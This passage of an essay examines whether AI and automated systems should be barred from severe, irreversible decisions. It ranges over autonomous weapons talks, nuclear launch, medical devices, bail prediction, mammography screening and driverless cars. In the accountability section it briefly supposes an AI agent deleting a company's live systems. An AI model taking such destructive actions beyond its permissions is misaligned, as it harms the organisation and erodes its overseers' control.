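States have discussed autonomous weapons for over ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. The convention's expert group met for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. At the preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. According to a separate United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that it does not read the agreed words on human judgement and control as requiring constant direct human control.

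Most governments want to go further. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. But the vote couldn't bind the convention's parties, who met in Geneva the following month.

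That conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia says the existing laws of war are enough. Most states think those laws were not designed for automated targeting. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Farge (2026) counts around 100 countries in favour of binding rules and notes that some observers want a new process outside the consensus system.

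Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely. The ICRC wants rules before such use becomes widespread, and cites as a precedent blinding laser weapons, which states prohibited before they were widely used. Acting early preserves the option of a ban, which is much easier to agree on before armies depend on the weapon.

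Little of what the negotiators have discussed would require a person to make the final decision on each target. The 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to secure this by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, by preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human involvement, and by making sure that someone could switch it off in time. A commander could meet all these requirements without seeing the person the weapon kills.

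The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The restricted weapons can also kill people, for example by destroying a tank with a crew inside. Whether the ICRC would prohibit a weapon therefore depends on how predictable it is and what it targets, not only on how severe the consequences could be.

### Nuclear launch

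Some nuclear powers have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In a 2022 paper for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That wording covers both the launch and the warnings on which a leader would act. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. Both are political promises that other countries have no good way to check.

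People usually cite the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he was right. Petrov drew on knowledge of the world that the system lacked. But one good decision doesn't show that people would usually get this right, and a future system might well include that knowledge.

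Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued the opposite in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They feared that faster missiles would leave a president too little time to respond, and suggested an automated system that could launch a retaliatory strike. The worry is real for a country whose weapons an enemy could destroy on the ground. A country with submarines at sea has less reason to hurry, since it can still retaliate a day later. Waiting for a human decision does such a country little harm, while a mistaken launch could kill millions. This is probably a better reason for barring automated launch than severity alone. It also helps explain why governments that resist a treaty on autonomous weapons can accept human control over nuclear launches.

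### Machines that already act with lives at stake

Barring machines from every decision with severe and irreversible consequences would prohibit some widely accepted devices, such as the implanted defibrillator, a small device under the skin with a wire to the heart. It measures the time between beats, and if the heart races above a programmed rate for long enough, it gives an electric shock without waiting for a doctor to approve it. The patient may already be unconscious, and without a shock the most dangerous rhythms kill within minutes.

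These devices make mistakes, but they can be programmed to make fewer. In a trial of 1,500 patients, published in 2012, Arthur Moss and colleagues compared conventional settings with two that made the device require more evidence before acting on its own. Devices that reacted only to heart rates of 200 beats a minute or more cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by about 79% and the risk of death by about 55%. Devices that waited longer before acting cut inappropriate treatments by a similar amount.

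Automatic emergency braking is another example. Cameras or radar measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the car is closing on it. The system warns the driver and brakes if the driver doesn't react. The European Union has required it in all new cars since July 2024. Jessica Cicchino of the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that cars with a warning and automatic braking ran into the back of other vehicles about half as often as cars without them. Sometimes a car brakes when nothing is in the way, and the car behind may hit it.

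At least four things might separate these machines from weapons: whether a person has time to decide, how narrow the trigger is, whether the people affected consent, and what the machine is for. Some weapons make useful comparisons:

| Machine | Time for a person to decide | What triggers it | Consent | If it works perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | None | A dangerously fast heartbeat | The patient agreed | The patient survives |
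| Emergency braking | None | An obstacle the car is about to hit | The driver, perhaps; other people, no | Nobody gets hurt |
| Ship's anti-missile gun | Seconds | A fast object heading for the ship | No person is the target | The missile breaks up |
| Anti-personnel mine | None once someone steps on it | Weight | None | Someone dies or loses a leg |
| Drone that hunts people | Varies | A likeness to a target profile | None | Someone dies |

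If a defibrillator had to wait for a person to approve the shock, the patient would die. But lack of time can't be the whole justification for letting a machine decide, because soldiers in a firefight also have little time, and an army can create the shortage itself by buying faster weapons.

How closely a trigger tracks the reason for acting seems to matter more than how narrow it is. The trigger of an anti-personnel mine is about as narrow as a trigger can be, yet most states have banned these mines. A defibrillator responds to a dangerous heart rhythm, which is exactly what the shock is meant to stop, although the device can misread the rhythm. A mine responds to weight, so a child can set it off as well as a soldier. A drone that recognises uniforms does better, but it can't tell from the uniform whether a soldier is surrendering.

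Consent strengthens the case for letting an implanted defibrillator act on its own, since the patient can have a doctor turn it off. The driver behind a car that brakes automatically never agreed to the risk, but few people object to emergency braking for that reason. Consent may matter most when a machine imposes a risk on someone who gets nothing in return.

The remaining difference is one of purpose, since a weapon aimed at people kills when it works as intended, whereas a death involving a defibrillator or emergency braking means that something has gone wrong. Greater accuracy therefore removes the harm from defibrillators and brakes, but with the weapon it only changes who is harmed. A bar on machines deliberately imposing severe harm would allow the defibrillator, the brakes and the ship's gun, but not the drone. It would also rule out automating some peaceful decisions, such as sending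 a convicted person to prison, where the harm is part of what the court intends.

But a rule based on purpose would, uncomfortably, let a machine choose who gets a liver transplant. Ranking patients isn't intended to kill anyone, though when two patients need the same liver, one may die even if the ranking is perfect. Whether a machine may make that choice seems to depend less on how bad the loss is than on whether the patient who isn't chosen is owed a reason, and from whom.

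## Judgement, accountability and the right to challenge

The patient who doesn't get the liver could object to how the decision was made. She could say that ranking patients takes judgement and software can only calculate, that nobody will answer for the ranking, or that nobody explained it to her and listened to her reply. If the ranking depended on how long each patient would live with the new liver, she could also say that nobody can know this. Philosophers and lawyers have developed each of these objections into an argument against letting machines make certain decisions.

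### Judgement and calculation

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. It disturbed him that some psychiatrists wanted programs like it to treat patients. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) contains two arguments that are easy to run together. One is that nobody knows how to make computers wise, so people shouldn't yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. The other is that a computer shouldn't replace a psychiatrist or a judge however well it performs, because those jobs depend on respect and understanding between people, and human concerns are foreign to a machine. A wise enough computer would defeat the argument about wisdom but leave the other one standing. (Weizenbaum listed irreversible side effects separately, as a further reason for caution.)

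In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning, which is what computers do, is calculating with representations of the world. Judgement also requires a commitment to the world itself, so whoever is judging must care whether they are right. Suppose a patient's file records a normal liver test while she sits in the clinic with yellow skin. A system that only reckons will rank her by the file, whereas a doctor with judgement will realise that the file must be wrong and order another test. Smith didn't rule out machines that could judge, but he thought existing methods weren't leading to them.

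The argument from judgement is that some decisions require judgement, and machines can only calculate, which is no substitute. How strong the argument is when applied to the AI models of 2026 depends on what "judgement" includes. If it means noticing that a file doesn't fit the patient, the argument is much weaker than it was, because a model given the file and a photograph can point out the mismatch.

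Kappen, Noordegraaf and colleagues (2020) give a more exact version for hospitals in *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation*. They call information uncertain if doctors know the probabilities and ambiguous if they don't, for instance when two examiners read the same test differently. They argue that decision tools handle ambiguity badly because they need quantities as inputs, whereas doctors cope by recognising familiar patterns. A model that can process a nurse's notes and generate a follow-up question no longer needs every input as a number.

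But Kappen and colleagues also describe an ambiguity that they call ethical. Drugs that prevent nausea after surgery carry a tiny risk of a fatal heart rhythm. Even a more capable model can't work out from the medical facts whether avoiding a day of vomiting is worth a one in 100,000 chance of death, because the answer depends on what the patient cares about. The patient should therefore decide, rather than a doctor, and software could present the choice to her.

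Some defences of human control depend entirely on the relative ability of people and machines. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that people accept an AI system's recommendations by default where it has proved reliable, and that a human arbiter step in when signals conflict or the system is used outside its domain. This seems sensible, but the arbiter has less to do as systems get better at catching their own mistakes. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, writing in the MIT Sloan Management Review, fear that people who leave decisions to machines will come to think of what is right as merely the correct result of a calculation, a problem that better systems would make worse.

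### Outputs that say what is good

The philosopher Scott Robbins would draw the line by what the machine produces. A descriptive output describes how things are, such as "three people in this picture are carrying guns". An evaluative output rates how good or bad something is, such as "this is a worthy target" or "she is a strong candidate". In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), Robbins argues that people should not delegate evaluative outputs to machines at all, for four reasons: nobody can measure how effective such a machine is; machines lack the moral agency that evaluating requires; they should not be in a position to change people's values; and people assess an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI can't supply.

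Only the last of these clearly depends on ability, and it has weakened. Models now write fluent reasons for their outputs, although those reasons may not be what produced the outputs. In his dissertation, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins (2021) pointed out that a person who checks such reasons must already know which reasons are good, and argued that the person could therefore write them down as fixed rules and do without machine learning. That conclusion is hasty, because recognising a good reason is often easier than thinking of one. An experienced surgeon may see at once that a colleague's argument for operating is sound, even if they could not have come up with it themselves.

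There is a different objection to the claim about measurement. Software that decides whether a patient deserves a liver can't be checked against a known correct answer, but neither can a hospital's ethics committee. If that disqualifies the software, it seems to disqualify the committee too. Robbins can fairly reply that people assess the committee by its reasons, and that its members have the standing to say what matters. But the case against the software then depends mainly on reasons and moral agency, and little on measurement.

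It is also easy to turn an evaluation into a description. Suppose a transplant service adopts the rule that livers go to whoever is most likely to die within three months without one. The software then only estimates the chance of death, a descriptive output that doctors can check against what happens. People made the evaluation when they adopted the rule. In a talk also called *What Machines Shouldn't Do*, Robbins (2023) says that human beings must always decide how to employ evaluative terms, and the people who wrote the rule arguably did. So a ban on evaluative outputs might permit a fully automated ranking, as long as someone had spelled out the values beforehand. The patient would still lose the benefit of discretion, since nobody could depart from the rule if the people who wrote it hadn't anticipated her case.

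Some judgements belong to particular people however good AI models become, because skill doesn't confer authority. A stranger with excellent taste has no authority to name your child. Similarly, a community might reasonably want to decide for itself who gets a scarce liver, even if a machine would decide more wisely. But the community can exercise its authority by choosing the rule, so this argument doesn't show that a person must apply the rule to each patient.

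### Who answers for a machine's mistake

According to the IBM slide of 1979, a computer can never be held accountable. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine that learns does harm, no person can fairly be held responsible either. He called this the responsibility gap. People are responsible, he reasoned, only for what they can foresee and control, and a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory will do things that neither its maker nor its operator can foresee or control.

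Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The designers may have warned that it would sometimes pick the wrong target, and the commander who ordered it into battle didn't choose this attack. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. The question now goes well beyond weapons. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow, 2025) gives prison and housing loans as further examples of high-stakes decisions by AI.

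Responsibility most obviously falls on whoever deployed the machine. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) consider AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. If an agent deletes a company's live systems, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Medsker and Virmani think calling the agent "autonomous" hides these choices, because the word suggests a moral agent when engineers mean only that the software runs without a prompt at each step.

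Matthias's premise about foresight also looks too strong. A hospital may be unable to predict which patients its software will rank wrongly, but it can predict that there will be some. It also controls whether to use an unpredictable machine where mistakes kill people. The law already holds people responsible for this kind of choice in some areas. For example, someone who keeps a tiger usually has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if they built the cage carefully.

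Defenders of the responsibility gap can reply that paying is different from being to blame. If the hospital's insurer compensates the family of a patient who died, nobody has yet admitted to wronging her. Medsker and Virmani themselves think there is a real vacuum of responsibility, because many parties contribute to what an agent does, it acts faster than people can intervene, and the law expects a sequence of human decisions. But a legislature could fix much of this by naming one party that must answer for the system. Some harms would still be nobody's fault, as when a careful surgeon loses a patient.

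Requiring a person to sign off each decision can make accountability worse. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people take the blame for an outcome they had no real control over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against adding people to chains of AI agents merely to absorb liability. If a junior doctor has to approve 200 rankings a day, the family will know whom to sue, but she could not have prevented the mistake. It would be better to hold the hospital's medical director accountable, because the director can change the software or switch it off. The accountability argument therefore supports making someone with power over the system answerable for it more than it supports barring AI from the decision.

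### Bearing the weight of a correct decision

Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that letting an AI system make a severe, irreversible decision about someone wrongs that person, even if a human would have decided the same way. She thinks that judges and doctors have duties to the particular people in front of them. One of these is recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to anyone simply as a person. To respect someone in this way when sending him to prison for life, a judge must take the decision as her own and be aware of what it will do to his life. An AI system can't do this because it isn't the right kind of moral agent.

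An overworked magistrate who gets through forty cases before lunch doesn't bear much moral weight either. Susienka's best answer is probably that the magistrate is failing at something he could do, and that the defendant can demand he do it. But this shows that a human decision is necessary for recognition, not sufficient. She concedes this when she doubts that officials who merely sign off an AI system's conclusions would solve the problem.

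A defendant may prefer to be judged by a machine if he cares more about a lower risk of wrongful conviction than about being recognised by the person who convicts him. If the respect is owed to him, it seems he should be able to waive it, and then the argument supports a right to a human decision instead of a bar. Susienka does argue for a right, and only in some high-stakes cases that the public should help to choose. She also thinks that people who have to apply a law to a human being keep asking whether the law is just, and that a society loses this habit when it automates the job. This argument might support a bar, since a defendant could not waive society's interest in keeping the habit. But nobody has measured how strong this effect is, and judges have applied harsh laws for centuries without much complaint, so it seems a weak basis for a general prohibition.

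### Reasons and a hearing

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, applied for federal housing assistance, and an automated background check turned up damaging information that wasn't about her. The refusal came undone only when one conscientious official looked into it. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil told this story, and Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, treats it as the best case for the right he goes on to reject. (Susienka cites him as one of its advocates.)

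The argument for requiring a human decision rests on contestability, the practical ability of the person affected to learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it changed. A public body that refuses someone housing owes her its reasons and a chance to answer them. On this view, only a person can give reasons and respond to hers, so a person must decide. Huq adds that people already shape these systems when they choose the data and the goal, so a right to a human decision is meaningful only if it requires a person to consider her case after the machine has classified her.

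Huq doubts that taking part has much value apart from its effect on the outcome. He says that most defendants already find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm, and that a hurried official who goes through your failings and may dislike you can be more humiliating than a machine. He suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than an "aesthetic preference", which later generations might not share. Cary Coglianese agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He notes that people who have used eBay's fully automated dispute tool are more inclined to return to the site than people who never had a dispute. But unlike eBay's customers, who can take their business elsewhere, Catherine Taylor couldn't apply to another government.

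Huq raises more serious objections to review as a way of correcting mistakes. He expects that the people who appeal will often be those with money, education or time, and that some of their appeals will lack merit. Suppose a benefit office with a faulty database refuses 100 claims, 30 of them wrongly, and 20 claimants appeal because they have a relative who is good with forms. On average, six of the 20 deserve to win. If the reviewer upholds five of those six appeals but also wrongly upholds four of the other 14, the review corrects five mistakes, makes four new ones and leaves 25 people wrongly refused. Repairing the database might have helped most of the 30 at once.

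These invented figures make review look bad, but they give every mistake equal weight. If a wrongful refusal leaves a family without food and a wrongful payment costs the office a few hundred euros, the five corrections do far more good than the four mistakes do harm. Huq is right that undeserved awards also have victims, especially when a dangerous defendant goes free. Whether review is worthwhile depends on which kind of mistake does more harm, and on whether reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce.

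Huq also argues that an appeal is often pointless where the law lists the relevant facts, because a claimant's new reasons can't count. This doesn't fit Taylor's case, because she needed someone to see that the information was false, not to consider an unusual reason, and a fixed list of relevant facts doesn't help if the facts are wrong.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a system is well calibrated if about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk go on to do what it predicts. Huq's meaning is broader and includes privacy, equality and due process (fair procedure). But such a system can still be wrong about Taylor, and testing it on the whole population may never reveal her case. Kaminski and Urban therefore argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to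 systemic regulation. The two work well together, since an appeal can lead auditors to a fault that affects thousands of people. Huq accepts that individual reviews might be useful for diagnosis.

Giving reasons for a decision no longer requires a person. *Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes Nevada's plan to have generative AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, which officials hoped would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise each draft, and the department would investigate any disagreement. Claimants would receive reasons, but if the referee signs whatever sounds convincing, showing that those reasons are wrong may not change the result. The arrangement also makes it easier for the referee to agree with the draft than to disagree.

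Contestability therefore depends on whether somebody with the power to change the decision will respond to a good objection. In principle a program could do this, by comparing the damaging record with further details about Taylor and withdrawing the refusal if they didn't match. A person is still useful when the objection is to the program itself or the rule it follows. Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a similar position in *The Right to a Human Decision*. He concludes that the European version of the right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, and proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" instead of a general right to have someone inside it.

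Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. They reply to defenders of automation that evidence of officials deciding badly therefore doesn't show that a machine would do better. Huq partly allows for this, accepting that someone might legitimately complain if an algorithm settled a question of values. But he calls this a complaint about using an unsuitable method, which brings the dispute back to judgement.

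### Predicting one person's future

The patient's last complaint was that nobody could know how long she would live. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a general case against decisions of this kind. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict something about an individual's future and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples and examined eight closely, including tools for setting bail, investigating families, hiring staff and making loans.

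Developers usually defend these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that seven recurring flaws undercut those claims and that better engineering can't easily remove them. One flaw is that the system often predicts the wrong thing. ImpactPro was meant to select the patients with the greatest medical needs for extra care, but it predicted healthcare costs, which can be low for very ill people who have poor access to care.

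A system can also go wrong when it is used in a place unlike the one its training data came from. Courts in some American jurisdictions used a risk tool even though violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common there as in the tool's training data. Its thresholds were therefore badly wrong, and too many people stayed in jail.

The future may also be hard to predict with any method. The company Epic sold American hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a measure where 1 means the tool always rates patients who develop sepsis as higher risk than those who don't, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A 2021 study found 0.63. Newer models may well do better, but any model can find only so much in a record. Whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on a job offer or a fight that hasn't happened yet.

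Acting on a prediction can change the outcome too. Setting higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. People also adapt to the way they are scored. One proposed American score would have allocated kidneys by the years of life a transplant would add. It would have given patients a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed at a younger age, and so a reason not to look after their kidneys.

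Another flaw is that people may be unable to challenge a decision effectively. A Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused around 30,000 parents, who had no effective way to object. Wang and colleagues argue that a proper appeals process would use up much of the money that automation is supposed to save. The remaining flaw is that a system can perform worse for some groups than others, or pass a statistical test of fairness and still entrench old inequalities.

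Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a good enough developer could meet it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI cannot predict the future* describes the 27 questions that Wang and colleagues wrote for campaigners and developers to ask. The wording of their conclusion has shifted a little. In a February 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization presumptively illegitimate, while in the abstract of the version published in 2024, they say that it fails "on its own terms".

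Judges who set bail also predict what a defendant will do, and like the software, they don't know about the job offer or the fight that could change it. If a legislature bans the software but still requires the prediction, the judge has to guess instead. The best reply is to stop basing the decision on a forecast. A transplant service can give the liver to whoever is sickest today, which involves less guesswork than working out who would live longest with it. A court can punish someone for what he did without predicting what he might do. But this argument against forecasts applies to people as much as to machines. If it justifies a ban, the ban should stop officials from using the score even as decision support.

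These decisions are also as hard to check afterwards as the bank's refusals, because a defendant who stays in jail can't show how he would have behaved outside. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all four critics of predictive optimization, connects prediction with the effects of acting on it. One could test those effects by introducing a tool in some courts and not others, and comparing what happens to the defendants. That wouldn't reveal which individuals were wrongly jailed, but it might show whether the tool did any good.

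### The same arguments applied to trivial decisions

If severity or irreversibility were the reason for a bar, the properties behind these arguments should turn up only in grave decisions. They don't:

| Property | A trivial decision that has it | A grave decision that largely lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| It takes a judgement of value | Choosing the best cake at a village fair | Shocking a patient whose heart rhythm is deadly |
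| Nobody could foresee the machine's choice | Where a lift that learns from its passengers should wait | Inflating an airbag at a fixed force of impact |
| The person should get reasons and a hearing | A €60 parking fine | Braking before the car hits someone |
| It rests on one person's future | Guessing whether a viewer will finish a film | Stopping a pension because the pensioner has died |

A driver who gets a mistaken parking fine and a mother who is about to lose her child both deserve an explanation, because authorities owe one to the people they make decisions about. The mother deserves a far more thorough hearing, before anyone acts, because the harm to her is much worse and may be permanent. Severity and irreversibility determine how much a legislature should spend on protecting her, but they are not the reason she is owed protection.

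Susienka's argument is the hardest to fit into this pattern. A €60 fine carries hardly any moral weight, so severity might seem to create the duty to bear that weight rather than merely enlarge it. But her premise about moral agency, not severity, explains why a machine can't perform the duty, and that premise is equally true of a machine that issues parking fines.

In 2021, Robbins suggested keeping machines away from evaluative outputs with "morally significant consequences", but the abstract of his 2025 article leaves out that qualification. He may have changed his mind about whether the stakes should matter, or only changed his wording. The broader version is more consistent, since nobody can test a machine that judges cakes any better than one that judges people. But a legislature would have little reason to regulate evaluations with such low stakes.

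## When a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person

Barring a machine from a decision also does harm if the people who decide instead make more mistakes. Suppose doctors miss 30 tumours in every 10,000 scans and software would miss 20. A law that requires a doctor to decide then leaves ten more patients with untreated cancer for every 10,000 scans, and some of them will die. Their deaths are as severe and irreversible as those the law was meant to prevent. They are also harder to notice, because a patient whose doctor missed a tumour can't know that the software would have found it.

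The best argument against a bar is probably that the machine makes fewer mistakes than a person. A legislature that knows both error rates and still forbids the software has chosen the higher rate, so defenders of the bar can't answer that the legislature isn't to blame for doctors' mistakes. They have to show either that the machine doesn't do less harm or that something besides the amount of harm matters.

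### Clinical and statistical prediction

Researchers began comparing people with formulas well before a computer could have made the decision. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished between a clinician reading a person's file and forming an impression, and a clerk putting the facts into a fixed formula. He found about twenty studies that compared the two on questions such as which students would fail and which parolees would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

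Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, counted 136 studies comparing the two and called the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

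In about half of the studies, the formula and human judgment were close to a tie. Where they tie, error rates give no reason to prefer the formula, and a legislature can choose on other grounds.

Part of the formula's advantage is consistency. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* is a satire that treats algorithms as the established method and human deciders as a risky new technology. It cites pathologists who graded the same biopsies twice. Their two sets of grades had a correlation of only 0.63, where identical grades would give 1. A formula applied twice to the same facts gives the same answer both times, though that answer may be wrong.

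Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg can make a better prediction. However, people also overrule formulas for reasons that turn out to be much weaker.

### Bail in New York

Bail is a harder test, because a mistake can put someone in jail for months or free someone who commits a crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used the records of about 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict this from the defendant's age, criminal record and current charge.

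They then faced the same problem as the bank in the loan example, because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back. Their solution relied on differences in leniency between judges, to whom courts had assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict ones release 80. The researchers could take the lenient judges' 90, whose behaviour they knew, remove the ten with the highest predicted risk, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 that strict judges had released.

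The model did better than the judges. Judges had released almost half of the defendants it rated in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court. In a simulation, following the model would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

The second figure is less secure than the first. When following a model would mean jailing more people, its effect can be measured by removing defendants from the group that lenient judges released. Jailing fewer people means releasing some whom judges had jailed. Nobody observed how those people would have behaved if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues estimated it from similar defendants whom judges had released. If a judge jailed a man because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, the records would not show that he differed from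 the released defendants.

A missed court date may also be the wrong thing to predict. A judge might release a mother who is likely to miss her hearing because her children would lose their home if she were jailed, and her release would count as a mistake by the model's measure. Kleinberg and colleagues still found gains when they looked at other outcomes, including violent crime and the racial make-up of the jail population, but they could only check recorded outcomes.

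In contrast, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a later trial that randomised whether a judge saw a pretrial risk tool's recommendations. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model would have made them worse. This doesn't refute the New York study, since Kleinberg and colleagues trained their own model on hundreds of thousands of local cases. Language models have also improved a great deal since then. But the trial shows that whether an algorithm outperforms judges depends on the algorithm and the judges.

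*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, separates three questions that people often merge: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. The argument against a bar depends on the second question. On the third, the review finds that such tools have changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only slightly, if at all, so the gains in the New York study remain largely hypothetical.

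### Two trials of breast screening

The evidence is better in medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas on the image and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

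In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods cleared 98.5% of the women who had no cancer. Using AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, so the number of cancers found is an imperfect measure of screening. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round, and which are typically more aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which met the trial's aim of showing that AI was no more than 20% worse.

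At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial, so radiologists stayed in charge. The trial is strong evidence for using software to support radiologists' decisions, but it doesn't show what would happen if software decided alone.

A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot comes closer. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that her team applied two methods to the same 31,301 women. In the standard method, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, software classed low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read only the rest, with AI support. The software classed about two thirds of the examinations as normal without a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

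The partly automated method found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for the standard one. It also called back 14.8% more women for further tests, which failed the trial's requirement that recalls should not be appreciably worse. Some of the gain may therefore have come from a lower threshold for recall, which catches more cancers but also calls back more healthy women. Most people would probably accept a few more anxious weeks for healthy women in exchange for one more cancer found per 1,000, but the women being screened might want a say in that decision.

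The software in this trial could clear a woman but couldn't call her back. A legislature that required a person only for unfavourable decisions would allow this arrangement, because "normal" is the answer everyone hopes for. Yet a wrong "normal" is the mistake that can kill. (Nobody in the trial depended on the software alone, because radiologists also read all the examinations in the standard way.)

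### Cars with nobody at the wheel

The largest body of evidence on machines that act alone with lives at stake comes from driverless taxis, which Waymo runs in several American cities. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

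In those years companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each company report and judged whether a reasonable driver would have called the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Results also differed between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

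Waymo's own more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By the company's count, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. The advantage is greatest where people are most likely to misjudge something. An earlier analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

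If these figures are even roughly right, a law requiring a human driver for those miles would have caused dozens of serious injuries, with no obvious benefit to the victims. Nobody is owed a hearing before a car brakes, so the arguments about reasons and respect have little force here.

Driving is also unusually easy to check, because crashes come to light whether a person or a machine was driving. Cancer screening is nearly as easy to check, since most missed tumours eventually cause symptoms. But when a court denies bail, nobody discovers whether keeping the defendant in jail was a mistake. The case against barring AI is therefore much better supported for driving and cancer screening than for decisions by courts, banks and benefit offices.

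### Mistakes that a whole fleet makes

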